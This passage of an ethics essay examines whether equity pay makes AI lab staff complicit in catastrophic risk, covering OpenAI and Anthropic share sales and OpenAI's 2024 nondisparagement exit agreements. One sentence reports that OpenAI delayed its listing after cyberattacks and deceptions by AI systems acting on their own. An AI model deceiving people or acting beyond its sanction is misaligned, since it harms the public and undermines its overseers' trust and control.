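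The bonus is much better evidence than the shares that the employee has a stake in taking the risk. Shares can give their owner a reason for caution, because an accident would hurt the company, but their value reflects only the company's losses. If the accident killed a million people, this employee could lose at most $5 million in shares. With a 1 percent chance of such an accident, waiting would cost $100,000 and launching would cost $50,000 on average, so anyone guided only by the value of their shares would launch.

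Options can make this worse. Suppose an employee can buy shares for $80 each when the market price is $83, so each option is worth $3 if exercised now. The company then considers a gamble that is equally likely to move the price to $120 or $40. The average share price would fall to $80, but the option would pay $40 or nothing, an average of $20. The employee would gain on average from a gamble that is bad for ordinary shareholders. Someone with an early option at an exercise price of $1.30, like Anthropic's finance chief, would lose on average, as a shareholder would.

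All three employees contribute equally to the launch. If the launch is wrong, all of them are participants in Kutz's sense. Their pay could affect their complicity only by helping to show what they want the company to do.

### Wanting success and wanting the risk

People who own shares in an airline want it to make money, but most don't want it to skip maintenance. An AI lab employee can likewise hope that the company prospers by safe means. If the company found a way to earn the same profits without endangering anyone, the employee would lose nothing. Direct Sales, by contrast, would have lost almost all its business with Tate if he had started obeying the law.

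Critics might answer that the labs cannot earn these profits safely. Investors value the labs because they expect ever more capable systems, and the critics think that building these systems at the present pace is itself the wrongful act. If the critics are right, an employee who wants the shares to reach their expected value may also have to want the company to keep building at that dangerous pace.

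Even then, foreseeing harm is different from intending it. A dentist who pulls a tooth foresees pain but doesn't intend it, either as a goal or as a way to remove the tooth. An AI model's value doesn't come from its danger to the public, so an employee can want the model built while hoping it never harms anyone. The employee may still be reckless for accepting so much risk to others, but a salaried colleague who does the same work with the same beliefs is just as reckless.

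The case is different if an employee hopes the company will skip a safety test to launch before a competitor. Skipping the test is then a means to the profit, and the employee wants the company to impose a risk it could have avoided. If the employee also argues for skipping the test, we no longer need to infer intent from the shares.

Pasternak and Goodin hold that some ways of intending to profit from a wrong are themselves wrong, even for people who did nothing to cause it, if they act on the intention. Suppose a shopkeeper learns that someone is going to burn down a rival's shop. He has done nothing to cause the crime and can't prevent it, and he will gain the rival's customers whatever he does. If he borrows money to double his stock so that he can profit more from the fire, he is treating the crime as a business opportunity.

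The restriction to certain ways of intending to benefit matters. A shopkeeper who orders more food so that the town doesn't go hungry is also planning around the fire, and may also expect a profit, but it would be odd to blame him. The cases differ in whether the shopkeeper is exploiting the wrong or responding to it.

This idea covers some AI employees whom Hand's test would miss. For example, a receptionist might ask for more shares because they expect the company to beat its rivals by cutting corners. Their work makes no difference to the models, and they might not even want the corners cut, but they would be planning to profit from it. Someone who accepts the standard package and would happily have taken cash instead has no such plan. An employee who believes the company acts rightly isn't knowingly planning to profit from a wrong, although they might deserve blame for believing it too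 easily.

### When equity is ordinary pay

The court in *Lauria* looked for excessive charges because ordinary charges told it nothing about what he wanted. Equity is ordinary pay at AI companies. A fact is evidence of intent only if it is more common among people who have the intent than among people who don't. We can write this as

odds of intent after learning the fact = odds before × (P(fact if intent) ÷ P(fact if no intent))

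If a lab gives shares to everyone it hires, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. But suppose staff can swap part of their salary for additional shares, and 30 percent of those who welcome the risk do so, compared with 15 percent of everyone else. Learning that someone made the swap then doubles the odds that they welcome the risk, so an initial probability of 5 percent would rise to about 9.5 percent. Even the swap is weak evidence, because people buy shares for many reasons, including a belief that the company is careful.

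Standard pay can still give its recipients a motive. Everyone named in a rich aunt's will has a financial reason to want her dead, but we don't conclude that they all do. The motive matters more when there is other evidence against one of them. A financial motive could change what people believe as well as what they want, which is a question for the research on stock options and fraud.

Owning shares is stronger evidence of intent when the owner also has power over the company. In *Nye & Nissen v. United States*, a fraud case against a San Francisco egg, butter and cheese business, one defendant was the company's president and owned a third of its holding company's stock. Someone in that position can decide how the company makes its profits. Most AI lab employees can't, so their shares are weaker evidence that they support any particular decision.

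### Conduct that rebuts the inference

Even if a stake suggests that an employee wants the company to take the risk, their conduct can show otherwise. The best evidence is conduct that would be unlikely from someone who cared only about the share price. An employee might report a failed test when the report will delay a launch, refuse to approve a model they think is unsafe, or support a law that would slow the company down. They could also turn down a launch bonus, or ask the company to pay it for finding faults instead. A written objection to people who can act on it is better evidence than complaints to friends, partly because it can damage the employee's career.

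Small gestures count for less. After the agency warned it, Direct Sales stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets but kept selling lots of 1,000 and 500 at a discount. When the agency later asked it to drop the discounts, the company lowered its basic price to match. An employee who adds a mild caveat to a safety report while helping to rush the model out would be doing something similar.

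Employees who own no shares can still incriminate themselves by hiding a problem. In *United States v. Pecoraro*, a seller named Gross sold to illegal distillers and failed to report the sales. The judges held that he had taken an active part in the business and had a stake in it, because reporting the sales would have put an end to them. It didn't matter that he only wanted his profit. By that reasoning, a salaried tester who conceals a dangerous result would be more deeply involved in the launch than a shareholder who reports it.

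An employee who doesn't want the risk may still be contributing to a wrong through their work. If so, they need another defence, such as that their work makes the company safer. An employee can also care about money without wanting the risk. The job candidate who told Anthropic's interviewers that they wouldn't be happy if the stock fell to zero for safety reasons might still vote to stop the project.

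## Employee share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic: profiting while others bear the risk

An employee who never wanted the company to take risks can still profit from them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic sold billions of dollars in shares. Critics think this is unfair, whatever the sellers intended, because the sellers keep the profit from risks that everyone else shares.

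### What staff and founders sold

In October 2025 OpenAI arranged a $6.6 billion tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. More than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million because investors asked it to. Those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion in shares, and the others sold an average of roughly $8 million each.

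OpenAI held another share sale in August 2026, of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie* that the company bought the shares with its own money, whereas investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought them in the two previous sales. OpenAI decides who may take part in these sales, and in 2024 it threatened to exclude some former employees.

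A listing would loosen that control. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but it postponed the plan in September because it did not think the moment was the most "prudent" after several cyberattacks and deceptions by AI systems acting on their own. Its president, Greg Brockman, now expects the company to be ready in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). Safety failures have therefore already caused a small setback for OpenAI's staff, who have to wait longer for a public market.

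Anthropic started on a smaller scale, offering in 2025 to buy back shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion from people who had worked there for at least two years. They could sell up to a fifth of their holdings, and no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $350 billion, but they sold less than the investors wanted to buy. Those who kept their shares gained when Anthropic listed nine months later at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

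Existing shareholders supplied 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to the same total, so ordinary staff apparently sold nothing in the offering. The founders made $1.96 billion between them, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, by selling a small part of what they owned. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4 percent of his holding for $280 million and kept about 239 million shares and stock units, counting those in trusts, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*.

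Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that ordinary staff could sell in stages under the lock-up, which lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though the company's results can end it sooner. After the early selling windows, most employees must also use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They must wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Mint reported that many would have to wait 60.

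### Hansson's test for a fair risk

People who bought Anthropic's shares also took a risk. *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the first public trade was at $111.50 and that anyone who bought then had lost 27 percent by the close on 24 November. The founders' proceeds were unaffected. But the buyers chose to invest, stood to gain if the price rose, and could read Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A farmer who has never heard of Anthropic is exposed to the same risk of catastrophe, but owns no shares and had no chance to refuse.

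The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to judge this difference in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive. But Hansson doesn't think a large total benefit is enough to override it, because that would allow us to endanger a few people for everyone else's convenience. He concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

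Driving can pass this test because drivers put one another at risk. The risks needn't come from the same activity. I might accept some danger from your factory because I use what it makes and you accept some danger from mine. But the farmer imposes no comparable risk on Anthropic's staff. If the arrangement is fair to the farmer, it must be because of what AI will do for the farmer.

In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hansson and Hélène Hermansson distinguish between the people who face a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. Their questions include whether those who face the risk also benefit, whether they are informed and have a say, and whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. At an AI lab, senior staff with equity both decide and benefit. They also face the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, but they are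 a tiny fraction of the people who would die.

The test is about the risk, and staff pay is only one part of it. If everyone at Anthropic worked without pay, the farmer would be in just as much danger and would have no more say. Equity pay makes the arrangement less fair by giving a few people a large reward for a risk that billions share. It may also increase the risk if it changes what decision-makers choose.

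### The price of a delay

Suppose a safety test finds a problem, and an employee with $5 million in equity can decide whether to delay a new model. A delay would cut the equity's value by 10 percent and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the conflict is realistic. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

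The employee would lose $500,000. To work out the private gain, suppose the employee values their own life at $10 million, which is a little below the figures US agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules. A catastrophe would also destroy the $5 million in equity. The delay is therefore worth about

0.0001 × ($10 million + $5 million) = $1,500

to the employee, about 1/333 of what it costs them. But in a population of 8 billion, it saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives on average.

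More generally, let *E* be the equity, *V* the value the employee puts on their own life, *d* the fraction of the equity that a delay would cost, and *r* the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A purely selfish employee would choose the delay only if

*r* > *dE* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

The table gives this threshold for different numbers, along with the expected number of lives the delay would have to save to be worth it to the employee.

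| Equity | Fall in value from delay | Value of own life | Reduction in risk needed | Expected lives saved at that point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50,000 | 10% | $10 million | 0.05 points | 4 million |
| $5 million | 10% | $10 million | 3.3 points | 267 million |
| $5 million | 1% | $10 million | 0.33 points | 27 million |
| $5 million | 10% | $100 million | 0.48 points | 38 million |
| $44 million | 10% | $10 million | 8.1 points | 652 million |

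A larger holding raises the threshold, but never above *d*, because someone whose whole fortune is in the company also stands to lose it in a catastrophe. In the original example, even the employee with $50,000 would be better off refusing the delay, so a small stake doesn't remove the conflict when each person's share of the risk is so small.

Investors would do no better. The commentator Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome, so a higher risk of extinction need not make the shares look worse than the bonds. A 10 percent fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company would cost its shareholders $150 billion, or $187,500 for each life the delay saves on average. That is a small fraction of the $10 million we assumed the employee's life was worth.

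Few people are purely selfish, though. The delay's net cost to our employee is $498,500, spread over 800,000 lives, so the employee would prefer the delay if they valued each stranger's life at more than about 62 cents. Almost anyone who believed the numbers would choose the delay. But nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of extinction, and the employee has a financial reason to assume the change is zero. An employee who assumes this will consider only the $500,000.

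The employee in the example also has more power than most employees do. If speaking up raised the chance of a delay by only 1 percentage point, the average loss would fall to $5,000, the private gain to $15 and the expected lives saved to 8,000. But the damage to the employee's career wouldn't shrink in the same way, because managers may resent an objection whether or not it succeeds.

The calculation counts only people alive now, though extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. It assumes that the company's rivals don't use the delay to build something worse. If they did, *r* could be zero or negative, and an employee who refused the delay might be protecting the public as well as their equity. It also leaves out anyone who would die because the delay held back something useful.

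### Does everyone gain from AI?

Defenders of the labs can use that last omission to argue that the risk passes Hansson's test. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has warned that its technology could cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. If a cure is much more likely, the farmer may benefit from AI without owning any shares.

Suppose the same delay lasts three months. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or 2.5 million in three months. If the delay put off a complete cure for cancer by three months, it would cause about three times as many deaths as it prevented. A delay that costs shareholders money can therefore be bad for the public too, and it would be unfair to assume that an employee who opposes one is thinking about their shares.

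But delaying one model by three months would not necessarily delay a cure by three months, because doctors would still have to run trials and another company might find the cure first. The delay would still save lives on balance if the chance that it held up the cure was below about 32 percent (800,000 ÷ 2.5 million). The critics and the defenders disagree partly about that chance and partly about *r*, and neither side has good evidence about either.

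Hansson's test also requires that an arrangement benefit each person it puts at risk, so one that makes the average person better off could still fail the test for many people. A patient with six months to live might accept a higher risk of catastrophe for a faster cure, while a healthy 20-year-old has more to lose and can wait longer. Someone who loses their job to AI and can't pay for the new treatment may not gain at all. The right comparison for each of them is between AI development at the current pace and at a slower one, since most of the benefits that defenders describe would still arrive if the labs took longer.

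Even if everyone gained something, the system might be inequitable. Most people have no say in how fast the labs develop AI. A bystander and a lab employee might both get better medicine, but the employee would also get $30 million. Defenders could answer that labs need to offer equity to attract skilled researchers, and that the sellers pay tax. Tax returns part of the gain to the public, but mainly in the seller's own country, while the risk is worldwide.

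The reply may therefore justify the labs in taking some risk, but it does little to justify how the rewards are divided. Companies and governments mainly decide that. A single employee who turned down a tender offer would not make the bystander any safer or richer. The employee can do more about the unfairness by supporting rules that would give the public a say or a larger share of the gains.

### Selling and holding

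Selling the shares fixes only part of the problem for an employee who feels uneasy about owning them. The employee in the delay example has $5 million at stake. If they sell $4 million worth, a delay will cost them $100,000 instead of $500,000, and a selfish person would need it to reduce the risk by only 0.9 percentage points, rather than 3.3, to favour it. If they sell everything, any reduction would be enough, unless they expect more equity later. Someone who has to judge whether a model is safe therefore has a good reason to sell before deciding.

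Selling shares does not undo the benefit. Recipient, who unknowingly received embezzled money, would still have owed her debt if she had sold her circus ticket. If the company's conduct is wrong and its victims later have a claim against the people who profited, an employee who sold $4 million of shares has still profited by $4 million less what the shares cost them. The buyer, who paid the full market price, profits only if the shares rise further. A buyer who paid $111.50 a share for Anthropic on its first day of trading had no profit to give back a few days later.

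The sale also transfers the stake to the buyer. An employee who sells to a colleague who also approves safety tests deserves little praise for ending their own conflict of interest, because the colleague now has it. An outside investor usually has less influence over a model than an employee does, so selling to one can reduce the influence of money on safety decisions. The investor may care less about safety than the employee did, but that matters little when outside owners can't control the company.

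The effect of a share sale on a lab's finances depends on who buys the shares. When staff sell to investors such as SoftBank, the company receives no new money. When OpenAI bought its employees' shares itself in August 2026, it spent about $7 billion that could have gone to computers or safety research. Both kinds of sale also help a lab indirectly, because shares are more attractive as pay if staff know they will be able to sell them, though one employee's sale adds very little to this effect.

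Heavy selling could slow a lab down. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's prospectus, at an earlier stage of the offering, allowed up to 316 million shares to become available on the first trading day. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that insider sales, or the fear of them, could lower its share price and make it harder to raise capital. Its shares fell the next day amid worries about insider selling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, though technology shares were falling in general. An employee who thinks the company is dangerous might see this as a reason to sell, but one person's sales would hardly move the price.

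Share sales can also harm the buyer. If an employee learns of a dangerous fault and sells before the public finds out, the buyer pays too much, and the employee avoids a loss by keeping quiet. This would be wrong even if AI posed no risk to anyone else, and trading on confidential information can be illegal. Anthropic's trading plans make such sales harder because staff have to commit to a sale well in advance. But under the same rule, an employee who discovers a fault still has money tied to the share price while deciding whether to report it.

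The timing of a sale is weak evidence of what the seller thinks of the risk. Anthropic's staff may have held back in February 2026 because they expected the price to rise, wanted to avoid a tax bill, or had pledged their shares to charity. Someone who sells early may fear a catastrophe or want to buy a house. Tangermann acknowledges that it is impossible to determine why Anthropic's founders sold.

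### Do votes add responsibility?

Keeping shares could make an employee more responsible for the company's conduct if the shares let them help direct it, but at Anthropic they mostly don't. Class A shares, the kind the public bought, carry one vote each, but together they have only 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters. The other 50.1 percent belongs to a single Class F share held by Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody can outvote them. The founders decide by majority how to cast that share's votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can decide any such matter.

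If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. Class A holders would then decide the matter. But an employee with $5 million of stock at the listing price would hold about 60,000 shares, roughly 4 in every million counting all the options and stock units that could become shares. An employee with that many votes has almost no chance of deciding the result.

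On Lepora and Goodin's account, a vote that can't affect the result adds little or nothing to the voter's contribution. Kutz would say that an employee who votes for a reckless plan has joined in approving it, even if the founders could have approved it alone. Neither account makes an employee responsible for a plan merely because they owned a share that entitled them to vote on it. The founders are the clearest example at Anthropic of decision-makers who benefit from other people's exposure to risk, because they control the company's general shareholder votes and each still owns shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

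Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors, so even the founders don't choose most of the board. According to Financial Express, this gives the trust significant influence, although it doesn't run the company day to day. The trust is meant to ensure that Anthropic balances profit against its public purpose.

Staff other than the founders have a say over the trust. They receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters and no right to profits. According to Mowshowitz, employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An employee who keeps all their equity may therefore have very little of this power. If the trustees tried to stop something dangerous and were overruled, the employees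 who had voted with the founders would share responsibility for what followed, including those who had pledged shares to charity.

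## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024: equity made conditional on silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested equity units unless they signed a contract that banned them for life from criticising the company. Equity always gives people some reason to keep quiet about a company's faults, but OpenAI made silence a condition of keeping pay that employees had already earned, and those who signed may have been accomplices, victims or both.

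### How the contracts worked

OpenAI held its employees' units through a separate company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), Aestas would cancel all of a departing employee's units, including vested ones, unless the employee signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events. The clause described this release similarly and did not mention criticism, but it let the company require a document "in form and substance acceptable" to it.

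Employees saw the full contract only when they left. These are the main terms of the general release that OpenAI (2024) sent with its exit letter:

| Subject | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| Payment | Keeping the units that had already vested, and nothing else |
| Legal claims | Giving up almost every claim against OpenAI, including claims about whistleblowing |
| Criticism | Making no disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date |
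| Secrecy | Never revealing the terms, except to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parent or child |
| Breach | Paying for all the damage to OpenAI and returning the equity |

The ban on criticism, called a nondisparagement clause, appears to have covered true statements as well as false ones. The contract still allowed people to report to government agencies and to exercise other rights they could not legally waive.

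The exit letter gave employees 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained emails in which OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Employees who signed also had to declare that they were doing so without duress.

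The equity served as payment for signing, but former employees who signed could still lose it if they later criticised OpenAI. The company could then take back equity that had already vested. It could also claim its legal fees, as well as damages with no stated limit.

Even people who kept their units depended on OpenAI for the chance to sell them, because it decided who could take part in each tender offer. It could also buy out a former employee at market value at any time, which would end their chance of further gains. After one man refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he could not join future share sales, according to Vox. His units would have been worth a great deal on paper, but he would have had no obvious way to sell them while OpenAI stayed private.

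### The disclosures of May 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned". On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that exit agreements barred former staff from criticising OpenAI or mentioning the agreements themselves, which explained why they said so little. It also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had left without signing.

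Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, cast doubt on these explanations. She published an exit letter, signed by Kwon, that told employees they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. Altman's signature appeared three times on the Aestas agreement, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. This doesn't prove he was lying, since executives sign long documents without reading every clause. But it was his job to know what he was agreeing to, especially when signing for other people.

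OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo reported by NBC Los Angeles that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their nondisparagement clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees. Piper later wrote that the exceptions included Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI.

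### A threat that nobody carried out

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. If that is true, it owes nobody compensation for cancelled units. But the threat could still have done harm, since OpenAI would have had no need to cancel anything if every employee had believed it and signed.

The company's statement implies that some people refused to sign and kept their units. At the time, though, an employee with seven days to decide had an email from OpenAI suggesting that they could lose theirs by refusing, and the secrecy clause made it harder to find out what had happened to others.

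OpenAI gave a similar answer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Piper argued that OpenAI should have gone beyond this prediction and promised not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

### Protection for people who speak up

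In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The New York Times, quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, reported that the group accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics" to stop workers from voicing their concerns. The signatories asked AI companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection for people who went public after other methods had failed.

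The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts. A company that imposes a grave risk on the public may be acting wrongly without breaking any law, so an employee who exposes the risk may have no legal protection.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms.

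The 2024 exit release only partly matches the complaint. People who signed it could still give information to any federal or state agency, but they waived any money they might recover when an agency pursued a claim on their behalf, and any further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. The SEC pays whistleblower awards from its own fund, so a lawyer could argue that the waiver did not cover them, but an employee without a lawyer could easily have thought that it did.

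The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so a $10 million penalty could bring an award of $1 million to $3 million. For someone with $2 million in equity at risk, that might cancel out the financial reason for silence, unless they had given up the right to the award.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, went further. It bars developers of the most powerful AI systems from using contracts to stop employees who work on serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also bars developers from punishing such reports. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of another law, which answers part of the open letter's complaint. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in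 May 2025. As introduced, it would protect people who report serious dangers from AI and stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

These rules mainly protect reports to officials and managers. The California law would do little to protect a former researcher who knows of no specific catastrophic danger but wants to write a newspaper article saying that the company's leaders are too careless to trust. A nondisparagement clause is meant to prevent this kind of criticism.

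### What silence contributes

Silence can contribute to a wrong if someone would have acted differently on hearing the truth. A researcher choosing between two job offers might turn down a lab after learning that its last three safety managers had left in alarm, and a legislator might ask harder questions. On Donohue's account, such silence can amount to complicity if the person had a duty to speak. If nobody would have listened, a former employee's silence contributes little or nothing.

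The secrecy clause made former employees' silence misleading. Suppose 30 percent of people who leave a lab have serious safety concerns, and half of them would say so publicly if they were free to. Of 100 people who leave, 15 would speak up and 85 would stay quiet, including 15 who are worried. An outsider could reasonably estimate that someone who leaves quietly has about an 18 percent chance of being worried. If a contract silences all 100, the true figure is 30 percent, but an outsider who doesn't know about the contract will still estimate 18 percent, or may conclude from hearing nothing that hardly anyone is worried.

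The secrecy clause could therefore do more damage than an open ban on criticism, which outsiders could have taken into account. It also involved former employees who had no complaints, because those who never mentioned the contract helped to hide why others were quiet, even if they didn't mean to.

The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed the agreements. It proposed that everyone free to speak say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. At that point, only five people had publicly confirmed their release. Piper replied that many more had been released. About half a dozen people she had spoken to earlier told her that OpenAI had released them, and she had heard from nobody still bound, apart from those with mutual agreements.

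The signers may not count as a group that jointly kept OpenAI's secrets. Kutz holds members of a group accountable for what they intentionally do together, but each signer made a separate promise to OpenAI, and many may not have known who else had signed. On Kutz's view, a signer might share responsibility with OpenAI for hiding their own criticisms, but would not automatically share responsibility for the silence of the other 500.

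Separate confidentiality agreements also kept people quiet. Beth Barnes, who signed a nondisparagement clause and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, pointed out that these agreements already covered what employees had learned inside the company. The nondisparagement clause therefore mattered only for criticism based on public information. But a former safety manager who says "I no longer trust these people" reveals no secrets and might persuade a regulator to look more closely.

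### Signers who went on to judge AI companies

A former employee's silence matters more when other people rely on their judgment. The forum post listed former OpenAI staff in senior positions at government AI safety institutes and at organisations that test AI models. Its writers didn't know which of them had signed, but thought it would be hard to trust an evaluator who had promised not to disparage one of the companies they evaluate.

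Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had recently been subject to one of the agreements, thought they were exaggerating. He argued that most of these jobs did not involve public commentary on AI companies, and that officials usually avoid attacking particular companies. Some of the jobs also required people to give up their equity in AI labs. He doubted that signing was a serious breach of trust unless someone could show that it had affected a person's decisions. But he thought OpenAI was wrong to use the agreements so widely and so aggressively.

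An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, so Hilton is right that signing doesn't show that anyone gave biased advice. But we normally deal with such conflicts by disclosing them, and a person who had signed could tell a new employer about their OpenAI shares but not about the promise attached to them. They could have declined the job, or sold the shares and avoided decisions about OpenAI. Barnes sold her shares in 2023 because of her work at METR. Selling them removed her financial interest in OpenAI but did not release her from her promise.

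### Were the signers paid or threatened?

Suppose a robber takes your wallet and offers to return it if you promise not to warn the next person. You promise and get your wallet back, and the robber then attacks the next person. You are a victim, and getting your own wallet back is not a reward. Still, you protected your money by keeping quiet about a danger to someone else.

If the vested units already belonged to the employees, OpenAI was threatening to take their property, and those who signed only avoided a loss and did not profit from their silence. If the units were not yet fully theirs, keeping them looks more like a payment for silence, and the signers look less like victims.

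For comparison, Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed a secret nondisparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in 2022 after six months. He received cash for it and had no equity to lose. Refusing would have left him no worse off than before, so Anthropic was making him an offer rather than a threat. Coercion would therefore be a poor excuse if his silence had harmed anyone. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing.

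In a public response in July 2024, Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity but had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that it had been removing these terms since June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Former employees replied, disputing that the agreements had been unclear, and one said that theirs had been "very explicit" about secrecy.

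OpenAI could argue that it was making an offer too, because its staff had agreed when they joined that they would have to sign a general release to keep their units. That would justify asking for an ordinary release, but not one that bans staff from ever criticising the company. A customer who agrees to sign a form when returning a hired car has not agreed to such a ban either. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* makes a similar legal argument, that contracts generally need both sides to understand what they are agreeing to, and that a company can't normally add new terms without giving something new in return. If that is right, OpenAI was threatening to take units it had no right to take, though the piece was written without sight of the contracts and warns that California law might differ.

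If a threat forced the signers to promise silence, their promise has little moral force, like yours to the robber. In that case they can't defend their silence by saying that they gave their word, only by saying that speaking would have cost them too much.

### How much loss excuses silence?

Vox noted that OpenAI employees often expected most of their pay to come from equity, so refusing to sign could have meant losing more than half of what they had earned over several years. That would be a severe loss for someone who had borrowed against the units or had a sick child to support, but a researcher with savings and a choice of well-paid jobs would still be comfortable. Criminal courts rarely accept a threat to someone's property as an excuse for harming other people, and it would be strange if morality were much more lenient towards people who were already well off.

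But the excuse can be stronger for some kinds of silence than for others. If an employee knew about a fault likely to kill people, losing $2 million would not justify hiding it. If the employee merely thought that managers were too optimistic, and a hundred other critics were already saying so, it would be reasonable to keep the money.

The threat was also weaker than it looked, because the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, according to legal advice Barnes later received. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in units and expects to lose them and pay $500,000 in damages and legal fees if OpenAI wins. Speaking up then costs $125,000 on average if OpenAI has a 5 percent chance of winning, and $1.25 million if it has a 50 percent chance. An employee with a week to decide, who couldn't safely ask former colleagues for advice, would have struggled to tell which estimate was closer.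 Even a lawyer certain that the contract was void could not promise that OpenAI would invite a critic to its next share sale.

However, some signers may have kept quiet for reasons other than money. Barnes was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her units or stop her from selling them. She thought the agreement had affected her mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Another former employee signed a nondisparagement agreement in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and gave its staff no equity. We therefore can't infer from the size of someone's holding that they kept quiet for money.

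### Silence after the release

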